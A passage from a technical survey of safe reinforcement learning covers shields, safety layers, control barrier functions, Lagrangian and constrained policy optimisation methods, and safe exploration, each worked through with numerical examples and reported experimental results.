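where P is the probability of each next state s′, and p_min is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from there. A threshold of 0.05 allows the seven-step route, and one of 0.001 blocks it. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

Pranger and Könighofer's software, TempestPy, computes such shields for tasks that use the Gymnasium interface. They tested it on a grid where the agent could slip into lava with a probability of 0.1 on certain tiles. Shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and had only a few violations. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another grid, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. They set the shield's threshold to zero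 and assumed the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture. Each result is an average of five runs.

The threshold applies to each action separately. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that such a shield ignores the risk the agent has already taken. An agent that takes a 1% risk at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of a violation during the episode (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To keep the total below 1%, the designer would have to set the threshold at about 0.01% per step.

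Brorholt and colleagues deal with the case where the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. Their program estimates a range for each probability from the agent's experience and updates the shield as data accumulates. Suppose the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30%, and the threshold is 20%. A robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it.

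The robust shield is safer, but it can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action is acceptable. One method used for the ranges is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, which requires about 185 tries to estimate a single probability to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the shield blocks the action from the start, the agent never makes those tries and the range never narrows. An optimistic shield allows them, but the action's true risk may turn out to be 30%.

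### Correcting continuous actions

Motor commands can take any value within a range, so a program cannot check them one by one. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a safety layer that makes the smallest change needed to keep a measured quantity, such as a temperature, below its limit C. A neural network estimates how strongly each part of the action affects that quantity. If c̄(s) is the present value and g(s) lists these effects, the predicted next value is

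$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a$$

Because the prediction is linear in the action, the safe action a* closest to the policy's choice μ has a simple formula:

$$a^* = \mu - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g(s)^{\top}\mu + \bar c(s) - C}{g(s)^{\top} g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose a server room is at 24 °C and its limit is 25 °C. One unit of computing load adds 2 degrees, and one unit of fan power removes 1, so g = (2, −1). The policy proposes one unit of load and no fan, which would raise the temperature to 26 °C. The excess is 1 and gᵀg is 5, so λ = 0.2. The corrected action is 0.6 units of load and 0.2 of fan power, which brings the room to exactly 25 °C.

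The formula assumes that the action would break at most one limit at a time. It also accounts for only the next step, so it does not compute a winning region. A moving object may need several steps to stop, so Dalal and colleagues start correcting before it reaches the real boundary. In a task with a ball in a box one unit wide, corrections begin 0.1 units from each wall. This works where an action's effects show up quickly, but the car that enters an icy bend too fast would need a much larger margin.

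Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks with a ball or a spaceship, using DDPG, a learning algorithm for continuous actions. The layer prevented all violations in ten runs per task. Penalizing the agent for coming near the walls failed to prevent all violations at any of the six distances they tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

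These zero counts exclude violations during the earlier data collection. To train the network, the researchers ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each ending at a time limit or a violation. On a real machine, designers would need existing logs or a backup controller for this stage. The network's accuracy was a poor guide to safety. Repeating one random action throughout each episode during data collection gave more accurate predictions than choosing a new action at every step, but a less effective safety layer.

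*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, describes a later version called the unrolling safety layer. This layer adjusts the action in small steps to reduce a learned estimate of long-term cost, so it can account for delayed harm. However, the layer learns this estimate from training experience, so the estimate is unreliable at first.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h measures how far a system is from danger. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If q is the robot's position and v its velocity command, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

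$$\dot h(q, v) \ge -\alpha\big(h(q)\big)$$

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach danger, but it must slow down as it gets closer. At the boundary, h is 0 and may not decrease. Suppose h is the distance to an obstacle in metres and α(h) = 2h. The robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 1 metre away, but only at 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres. If the policy commands 1 metre per second straight at the obstacle from 10 centimetres, the filter reduces the speed to 0.2. The formula for the smallest correction is similar to the safety layer's, but the designer supplies h instead of training a network.

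The designer has to choose h so that the robot always has a permitted command it can carry out. If the robot can change its velocity almost instantly, h can depend on distance alone. For a heavy vehicle, h must also include speed, because the vehicle cannot stop at once. Krasowski and colleagues note that suitable functions are hard to find, especially when obstacles move.

### Training with the filter and running without it

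In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a barrier function as a safety filter during training so that a humanoid robot can later run without the filter. They remove it because noisy sensors make it unreliable on the real robot, which also has limited computing power. In simulation, the filter corrects unsafe commands, and the agent receives a penalty that depends on how far its command violated the barrier function's inequality and how much the filter had to change the command.

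A simulated point was first trained to reach a goal among obstacles, and each version was then tested in 1,000 random environments. The table gives the success rates.

| Used in training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than an agent trained with no protection. As with the puddle robot that records its proposed actions without a penalty, training gave it little incentive to avoid unsafe commands. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even an agent trained with penalties may keep unsafe actions in its final policy, so they leave the shield on after training.

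The penalty accounts for most of the policy's success when it runs without the filter. Policies trained with the penalty alone succeeded 91.9% of the time, and adding the filter during training raised this only to 92.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The filter helped more when training included random disturbances to the motion, raising the success rate from 87.6% to 91.7%. It also prevented violations during training, which the penalty alone did not. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy can run safely without the filter, but removing it raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. That rate may be acceptable for a robot whose collisions are harmless, but not for one that works next to people.

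They then trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its commands directed it straight at them, and it climbed indoor and outdoor stairs. On stairs with 30-centimetre-high steps, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier function, but it went up and down successfully with the CBF-RL policy. These demonstrations show that the behaviour can carry over to hardware, but the paper gives no failure rates for the real robot.

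### How far the guarantee holds

A shield can calculate correctly and still allow an unsafe action if its assumptions or sensor readings are wrong. The proof for the water tank assumes an inflow of at most 2 litres per second. If a new pump delivers 3, the shield still lets the valve open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could hold 102. If a faulty sensor reads 93 litres when the tank holds 95, three seconds at 2 litres per second could bring the level to 101.

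The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues offers no protection once the environment does something the abstraction rules out. The game counts such behaviour as a win for the controller, because the controller has to succeed only in environments that fit the abstraction. Krasowski and colleagues describe one remedy, by Fulton and Platzer, which compares the system's actual behaviour with several candidate models, so that safety requires only that at least one of them is correct throughout. For sensors, Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the designer must also verify that measurement errors stay within known bounds.

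Designers can allow for errors by making the abstraction more pessimistic, but the shield then blocks more actions. If the tank's designer assumes an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, the valve cannot open above 90 litres, even if the real pump never delivers more than 2. A shield can be proven to block no more than necessary, but only relative to the abstraction, so the proof doesn't rule out this over-caution. Krasowski and colleagues give the extreme case of an automated car that stands at the side of the road forever. Similar over-caution caused the early false alarms in MASE, which Wachi and colleagues describe as a variant of preemptive shielding.

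Computing a shield also takes much more computation as the model grows. A robot on a 16-by-16 grid with a remaining tolerance of 0 or 1 has 512 possible states. Adding one person who can stand on any square raises the number to 131,072, and three people bring it to about 8.6 billion. TempestPy lists every state individually, so Pranger and Könighofer limit it to small problems for now. For continuous systems, Krasowski and colleagues report that a widely used exact method for computing the safe set becomes infeasible above four state variables.

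The abstraction can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety, so the Seaquest shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. TempestPy's companion library generates the model automatically for grid worlds, but for other tasks the designer has to decide what to leave out and write the model by hand, which takes expertise that many reinforcement learning researchers lack.

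## Constrained policy optimisation and Lagrange multipliers

A designer who has no fallback policy and no model from which to build a shield can build the tolerance into the learning algorithm. The agent acts freely, the program measures the average cost of its episodes, and each update moves the policy towards more reward or less cost. The tolerance applies to the average, so individual episodes may exceed it.

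### The Lagrangian method

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy and J_c(π) for its expected total cost. The Lagrangian method combines the two into one score:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - C\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of each unit of cost. The method looks for the policy whose score is highest when λ takes the value that is worst for that policy:

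$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\pi,\lambda)$$

If a policy's cost exceeds C, the bracket is positive, so increasing λ lowers the score without limit. If the policy is within the tolerance, the bracket is zero or negative, so the score is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The policy with the highest worst-case score is therefore the one with the highest return within the tolerance, which is the solution of the CMDP.

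No program can try every λ for every policy, so the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on the reward r − λc, which is an ordinary learning task.
2. Measure the average cost and adjust the price, with a step size K:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + K\,(J_c(\pi_k) - C)\big)$$

The price rises while the agent is over the tolerance and falls while it is under.

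In the puddle room, the term λC is the same for every route, so the routes rank as they did under a fixed penalty. The learner takes the short route (14 − 2λ) when λ is below 2, the long one (10) when it is above 2, and never the middle one. With a tolerance of 1, K = 0.6 and a learner that finds the best route for each price at once, training goes like this:

| Round | λ | Route | Puddles | Next λ |
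|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | Short | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | Short | 2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | Short | 2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | Long | 0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.8 | Short | 2 | 2.4 |

From round 4 on, the robot alternates between the two routes, with an average cost of 1 and an average return of 12, the same as for the coin toss. But a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either the long route or the short one, which has twice the permitted cost.

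Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this. If some policy stays strictly within the tolerance and the multiplier updates never stop, the agent's long-run average cost meets the tolerance and its average return comes within KB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest gap between one step's cost and the tolerance. Counting each puddle episode as one step, B is 1 and the guaranteed average return is 11.7. The theorem gives no guarantee for the policy at any single round. To address this, they make λ part of the state, train one policy for many values of λ, and keep updating λ after training. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, instead learn a mixed policy, which, like the coin toss, draws one of several stored policies at the start of each episode.

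Guarantees of this kind can hide violations. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the usual bounds let a violation in one episode cancel against unused tolerance in another. In the puddle example, the net violation after 1,000 rounds is at most 4, although the robot exceeded its tolerance in 502 of them. The paper gives an algorithm whose total violation, counted without cancellation, grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) prove in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a method that updates policy and multiplier together can also keep this total growing more slowly than the number of episodes.

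### Why the cost oscillates

Real learners change their policies gradually, which makes the swings longer. In a simple model, the robot takes the short route with probability p and the long one otherwise. It starts at p = 0.5 and, after each round, changes p by a tenth of the gap between the two scores (4 − 2λ). The next table compares the ordinary update, with K = 0.5, to an update with a proportional term.

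| Round | λ, ordinary | Puddles per episode, ordinary | λ, with proportional term | Puddles per episode, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| 6 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 1.35 |
| 9 | 3.12 | 1.08 | 2.09 | 1.13 |
| 12 | 2.08 | 0.04 | 2.04 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 2.01 | 1.02 |
| 18 | 1.45 | 1.75 | 2.01 | 1.01 |

Under the ordinary update, the multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is above the tolerance. It therefore peaks in round 9, when the cost has almost fallen back to 1, and pushes the robot's puddle count to nearly zero. The multiplier then falls for too long, and the cost rises again.

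Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the ordinary update as integral control, in which a controller reacts only to the accumulated error. They replaced it with a PID controller, which adds two terms. With e_k = J_c(π_k) − C as the excess cost in round k and I_k as its running sum, never allowed below zero, the price becomes

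$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\,e_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_{k-1})\big)\Big)$$

The proportional term, K_P, responds immediately to the current excess. The derivative term, K_D, responds to a rising cost even before it reaches the tolerance, and ignores falling costs. In the right-hand columns of the table, K_P is 2, K_I is 0.5 and K_D is 0. By round 3 the multiplier is already 2.4, and the proportional term contributes 1.6 of that. The proportional term shrinks with the excess, while the running sum keeps the multiplier near 2, so the cost settles without falling below the tolerance.

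Stooke and colleagues derive the damping from an equation of motion. If the policy's parameters x change smoothly and e is the excess cost, then

$$\ddot{x} + \big(A + K_P\,\nabla e\,\nabla e^{\top}\big)\,\dot{x} + K_I\,e\,\nabla e = 0$$

This equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring with friction. The last term pulls the policy back to an excess of zero, and the middle term is the friction. Part of the friction, A, comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost, and the proportional term can only add to it. In the puddle model, return and cost are both linear in p, so A is zero, and without the proportional term the policy keeps oscillating.

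They tested the controller with PPO on Safety Gym. On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the ordinary update made the cost oscillate at limits from 50 to 200. The proportional term removed the oscillation while the reward stayed high. They also measured the total cost above the limit over all of training, on four tasks with four runs per setting. The proportional term lowered this total at every value of K_I below 0.1. At higher values, the ordinary update also kept the cost steady, but the multiplier jumped between extremes and the returns fell. Adding the derivative term removed the initial overshoot on the button task.

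This is good evidence that the lag in the multiplier causes much of the oscillation. But the designer now has three settings to tune, and the right values depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward in the puddle room were ten times larger, the robot would change route at a multiplier of 20 instead of 2. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. With this change, training on a simple navigation task went almost identically when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

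### Constrained Policy Optimization

A PID controller still measures a policy's cost before it reacts. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, try to predict the next policy's cost before the agent uses it. Their algorithm, CPO, relies on the cost advantage A_c(s, a). This is the extra cost the agent should expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. The predicted, or surrogate, cost of a candidate policy π is

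$$\tilde J_c(\pi) = J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]$$

The average runs over the states the current policy visits and the actions the candidate would take there, so the program can estimate it from data it already has. If the current policy has a discounted cost of 20 and the candidate's actions add 0.03 per step on average, the predicted cost with γ = 0.99 is 20 + 100 × 0.03 = 23. A surrogate for the return has the same form but uses the reward advantage A_r.

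The prediction becomes unreliable if the candidate behaves very differently, because it will then reach states that the current policy seldom visits. CPO therefore considers only candidates in a trust region around the current policy. It measures the difference between the two policies' action probabilities by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the visited states, and allows at most δ:

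$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde J_c(\pi) \le C, \qquad \overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

### What CPO solves at each step

A neural network has too many parameters for an exact solution, so CPO replaces the surrogates with straight lines and the divergence with a quadratic. Let x be the change in the parameters, g and b the gradients of return and cost, e the present excess cost, and H the matrix of the quadratic. The approximate problem is

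$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad e + b^{\top}x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx \le \delta$$

and its solution has the form

$$x = \frac{1}{\mu}\,H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$$

Here ν is a penalty weight on cost, like λ. CPO computes ν from scratch at every update instead of adjusting the last value, which removes the lag. The number μ sets the step length.

An example with two parameters shows how the step depends on the excess. Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.02, so that a step can be at most 0.2 long. Let g = (3, 4) and b = (1, 0), so that only the first parameter affects the cost.

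| Excess before | Step | Predicted excess after | Predicted change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | (0.12, 0.16) | −0.08 | +1.00 |
| −0.05 | (0.05, 0.19) | 0 | +0.92 |
| 0.10 | (−0.10, 0.17) | 0 | +0.39 |
| 0.30 | (−0.20, 0) | 0.10 | −0.60 |

In the first row the tolerance doesn't matter. In the second, CPO gives up some return to stop exactly at the tolerance, and in the third it removes an existing excess while still gaining return. In the last row, no step of length 0.2 can remove an excess of 0.3. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, which lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows:

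$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\; H^{-1}b$$

After either kind of step, a line search shortens the proposed change until the sampled surrogates and the divergence satisfy their limits. Achiam and colleagues also build in a margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps.

### The worst-case bound

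Achiam and colleagues prove that if CPO solves its surrogate problem exactly, the next policy's expected discounted cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; C + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the second term is 0.1414 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. But if each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound therefore rules out nothing. With the discount factor of 0.995 that the researchers used in their own experiments, the term is about 5,600 and the largest possible cost is 200.

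In practice ε is often well below 1, because the current policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero in every state and the new policy is similar. The second term falls below 100 only if ε is below about 0.07. The trust region does not ensure this, since it limits the average change over visited states while ε depends on the worst state. A smaller δ would help, but with ε = 1 it would have to be about 0.000000005 to limit the possible excess to one unit of cost. The researchers derived another update that guarantees policies stay within the tolerance if the first one does, but rejected it because its steps could be too small.

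*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on CPO, correctly describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each update. At ordinary settings, however, evidence that CPO is safe has to come from experiments.

### How CPO performed

Achiam and colleagues used two kinds of task. In Circle, a simulated robot earns reward for running round a wide circle but has to stay inside a band narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and avoids bombs. They trained a moving point, a four-legged ant and a humanoid, with five runs per task for the point and ten for the others. The comparison method used the ordinary multiplier update with the same trust region, so the methods differed mainly in how they set the multiplier.

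CPO brought the cost close to its limit in every task and mostly kept it there. The multiplier method usually ended within the limit, but its cost went above and below the limit during training. On Ant-Circle, the multiplier method's cost was roughly acceptable until the ant learned to run, at around update 350, and then spiked because the multiplier had not risen as fast as it needed to. In most of these tasks, the plotted cost includes the added safety margin. In a separate comparison of true costs, CPO came close to the limit without the margin and closer with it.

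A fixed penalty was hard to set. On Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 led to very high constraint costs, and with a penalty of 5, the ant never learned to earn any reward. These experiments support computing the multiplier at each update, at least with small networks and a single constraint. They do not establish that CPO is better in general, and simple Lagrangian methods later did as well or better in Safety Gym. Sun and colleagues add that CPO is hard to combine with other learning algorithms because it is closely tied to trust-region methods.

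### Penalties and barriers

Other methods replace the constraint with a term in the objective that depends on the average cost. If the puddle robot takes the short route with probability p and the long route otherwise, its return is 10 + 4p and its average cost is 2p, so the best choice within the tolerance is p = 0.5.

An interior-point method adds a barrier, a logarithm that falls to minus infinity as the cost approaches the tolerance. The robot then maximises

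$$10 + 4p + \frac{1}{t}\,\log(1 - 2p)$$

where t sets how sharp the barrier is. With t = 1, the best choice is p = 0.25, for a cost of 0.5 and a return of 11. With t = 5, the cost is 0.9 and the return is 11.8. The barrier thus keeps the robot below the tolerance but costs it some return. It also has no value when the cost is 1 or more, so a robot that starts on the short route cannot use it. Stooke and colleagues list these same drawbacks of IPO, an interior-point method for reinforcement learning, and add that noisy cost estimates can cause trouble too.

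An exterior penalty applies only to cost above the limit. With a penalty of κ · max(0, 2p − 1), the robot stops exactly at p = 0.5 for any κ above 2. This works where a fixed penalty per puddle fails, because the first unit of average cost is not penalised. P3O uses such a penalty. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, object that it needs a large enough κ, and that a large κ magnifies errors in the estimated gradients. APPO combines a multiplier with a penalty on the square of the excess, which damps the oscillations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this combination to limits on each state, using a neural network to supply a separate multiplier for every state.

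### Adjusting the correction to the slope

Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO) is based on the observation that the same excess over the tolerance can require a large or a small change to the policy, depending on the gradient of the cost. If the cost is 5 above the tolerance and its gradient has length 10, the nearest policy on the boundary is about 5/10 = 0.5 away in parameter space. If the gradient has length 1, it is about 5 away. A correction that suits the second case would badly overshoot the boundary in the first.

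Belouadah and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary multiplier but add a second price while the policy is over the tolerance:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0, e)}{\lVert \nabla e \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small number ε prevents division by zero, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction is meant to remove. With α = 0.3, the extra multiplier in the example is 0.015 on the steep slope and 1.5 on the gentle one. Multiplying these values by the gradient gives parameter changes of 0.15 and 1.5, or 30% of the distance in each case. The extra multiplier is zero once the cost is within the tolerance, and the paper proves that the original and modified problems have the same candidate solutions.

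The researchers trained CSPO and 11 other methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five runs each. The table gives return and cost for seven tasks, averaged over the middle half of the results from the last 100 rounds of training.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 |
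| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,417 / 26.4 | 6,213 / 18.3 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,639 / 28.1 |
| CarButton | 0.7 / 23.4 | 0.5 / 25.8 | −1.4 / 32.7 | 0.9 / 33.3 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 26.7 / 27.4 |
| PointButton | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 7.0 / 25.0 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 22.6 / 26.9 |

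CSPO kept its average cost within the limit on all nine tasks. Its gains in return were often small compared with the variation between runs. On Ant, for example, the uncertainty ranges of CSPO and the PID method overlap. CSPO was not the best method on every task. On HalfCheetah it had a return of 2,008, while FOCOPS, another method that avoids CPO's computationally demanding matrix calculations, had a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3. No method did well on CarButton.

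The PID method's low returns on the navigation tasks contrast with the results Stooke and colleagues reported, probably because its settings did not suit these tasks. CSPO had some advantage in this comparison because the researchers used a different α for each type of task, 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation. They also propose setting α to the excess cost divided by the tolerance, up to a maximum of 1, so a cost of 35 with a tolerance of 25 gives α = 0.4.

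On Humanoid, CSPO took 2.3 rounds of training to bring the cost back to the limit on gentle slopes and 6.2 on steep ones. Recovery was also slower on steep slopes for Ant and HalfCheetah. The agents kept about the same return while recovering. CSPO is therefore slow by design where overshooting is likely, which preserves reward but prolongs some violations.

### Why violations come early in training

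All these methods usually exceed the tolerance at the start, because they learn which behaviour incurs cost from the agent's own costs. This is unavoidable for multipliers that start at zero. Once training settles, the proportional and derivative terms have faded and the multiplier depends only on the running sum, which grows only when cost exceeds the tolerance. If the final multiplier is λ*, the excess over all rounds must therefore add up to at least λ*/K_I. In the puddle model this is 2/0.5 = 4, and a proportional term cannot reduce this minimum.

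Each round can also contain many episodes. In CPO's Ant-Circle experiment, the program collected 100,000 steps before every update, which is 200 episodes of 500 steps. With 200 episodes per round, an excess of 4 puddles per episode would come to 800 extra puddles.

A larger K_I shortens this phase but makes the multiplier unstable. Starting with a high multiplier avoids the phase but reduces reward. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000 on their two simplest tasks, the agent stayed within its limit but could get much less reward. A high starting value may also stop being enough, because the multiplier needed can rise when the agent learns something new, as when the ant learned to run. Stooke and colleagues also note that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so the agent can go through many policies that violate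 the constraint before the multiplier takes full effect.

CPO does not need to build up a running sum, but an untrained network may start far above the tolerance, and the trust region limits how much each recovery step can correct. CSPO's extra penalty is zero until a violation occurs. The researchers measured how often each method exceeded the limit but excluded the first 30% of training, when violations are most likely.

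### What a stop rule does to the data

Ending episodes at the tolerance limits the harm from these early violations, but it also lowers the measured costs used to update the multiplier. On CarButton1, an unconstrained agent in OmniSafe's tests had an average cost of 343, which exceeds a tolerance of 25 by 318. If every episode ended at a cost of 26, the excess would be 1 and the multiplier would rise 318 times more slowly. If episodes ended as soon as the cost reached 25, the excess would be zero and the multiplier would never rise, however dangerous the policy. A designer can avoid this by giving the multiplier a lower tolerance than the one that ends episodes. With a multiplier tolerance of 15, episodes stopped at 25 would have an excess of 10.

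Stopping the episode also changes the returns. In the puddle room, stopping at the second puddle makes the middle route the best even at λ = 0. That route's cost equals the tolerance, so the multiplier can stay at zero.

CPO's surrogates and its KL divergence are averages over the states that the agent visited, and a stopped agent never visits the states beyond the stop. An update can therefore change the policy's behaviour in those states without limit and without raising the predicted cost. This matters if the operator removes the stop after training.

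### Robot foundation models and language models

Researchers now apply the same constrained updates to large pretrained models. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how SafeVLA trains such a model to complete tasks within a budget for each safety cost, using scenarios that provoke unsafe behaviour. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this training does not enforce any limit while the robot acts, and *SafeDojo* (2026) runs the constrained training in episodes simulated by a learned model to avoid risky exploration. For language models, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use human judgements to train one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is, then balance the two scores with a multiplier. They first required every response to have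 a harm score of at most zero, but this was hard to guarantee, so they limited the average instead. Harmless responses have negative scores, so nine responses at −1 can offset one at +8. After three rounds of training, human evaluators rated the language model Alpaca-7B as significantly more helpful and less harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method does not guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and replaces the limit on the average with one that must hold with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates text.

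## Exploring further without leaving the safe region

Constrained policy updates usually exceed the tolerance early in training. An agent that avoids every uncertain action stays safe but may never find the best policy. A puddle robot that knows only that its starting square is dry could stand there for all 12 steps of every episode. MASE had a milder form of this problem because its wide error margins kept it from exploring. To learn more, an agent has to collect data at the edge of the region it knows to be safe and use that data to determine when it can go further.

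### Exploring only where the agent can return

Standard exploration methods send the agent to states it has rarely visited. Their guarantees assume ergodicity, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other and so can eventually recover from any mistake. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that most physical systems are not ergodic; a helicopter, for example, cannot take off again after it has crashed.

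They therefore allow only exploration from which the agent can probably get home. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time, when it is in state s_T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_ret for which

$$\Pr\big(\text{the agent gets home from } s_T \text{ by following } \pi_{\text{ret}}\big) \ge \delta$$

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. *Leave no Trace* trains its reset policy by trial and error, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel calculate the return policy from a probability model before the agent moves.

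Three simpler definitions of safety fail:

- **A list of safe actions.** Suppose a move traps the robot one time in ten. With δ = 0.8, the robot may make this move twice (0.9² = 0.81) but not three times (0.73), so the move itself is neither safe nor unsafe.
- **The existence of a way back.** If one of two doors leads home and the other into a pit, a way back certainly exists, but a robot that cannot tell the doors apart may not find it.
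- **Planning with the average environment.** Suppose a door is either always open or permanently locked, with equal probability. On average it opens half the time, so the plan assumes that a robot that keeps trying will get through. If the door is locked, it never will.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm replaces δ-safety with a stricter condition that it can check quickly, so it sometimes rejects a policy that is δ-safe. It first computes the best return policy, then solves a CMDP that maximises exploration subject to the required probability of return.

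In their grid worlds, each square had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop any distance but climb only one level per move, so it could get stuck at the foot of a cliff. In one layout, a move east had a 0.8 chance of being safe, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. The algorithm overestimated the risk of failure by a factor of two, so it would make this move only if δ was about 0.6 or lower.

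On randomly generated grids, agents with the safety constraint uncovered more of the map than agents without it, which often got stuck early. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same with a simulated Mars rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. The table shows how much each rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
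|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no required probability of being able to return got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned using the average terrain did just as badly, even with a required probability of 0.98. These results support the constraint for an agent that has only one chance. They would not carry over directly to a simulator that resets after every failure, where getting stuck loses the agent only the rest of that episode. The large gain at 0.70 also comes from accepting up to a 30% chance that the rover cannot return.

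### Optimistic and pessimistic safe sets

A state can also be harmful even if the agent could return from it. To judge a state before entering it, the agent has to infer its cost from states already measured, usually by assuming that nearby states have similar costs. A designer can express this assumption with a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the cost can change per unit of distance, or with a Gaussian process, which treats the costs of nearby states as correlated.

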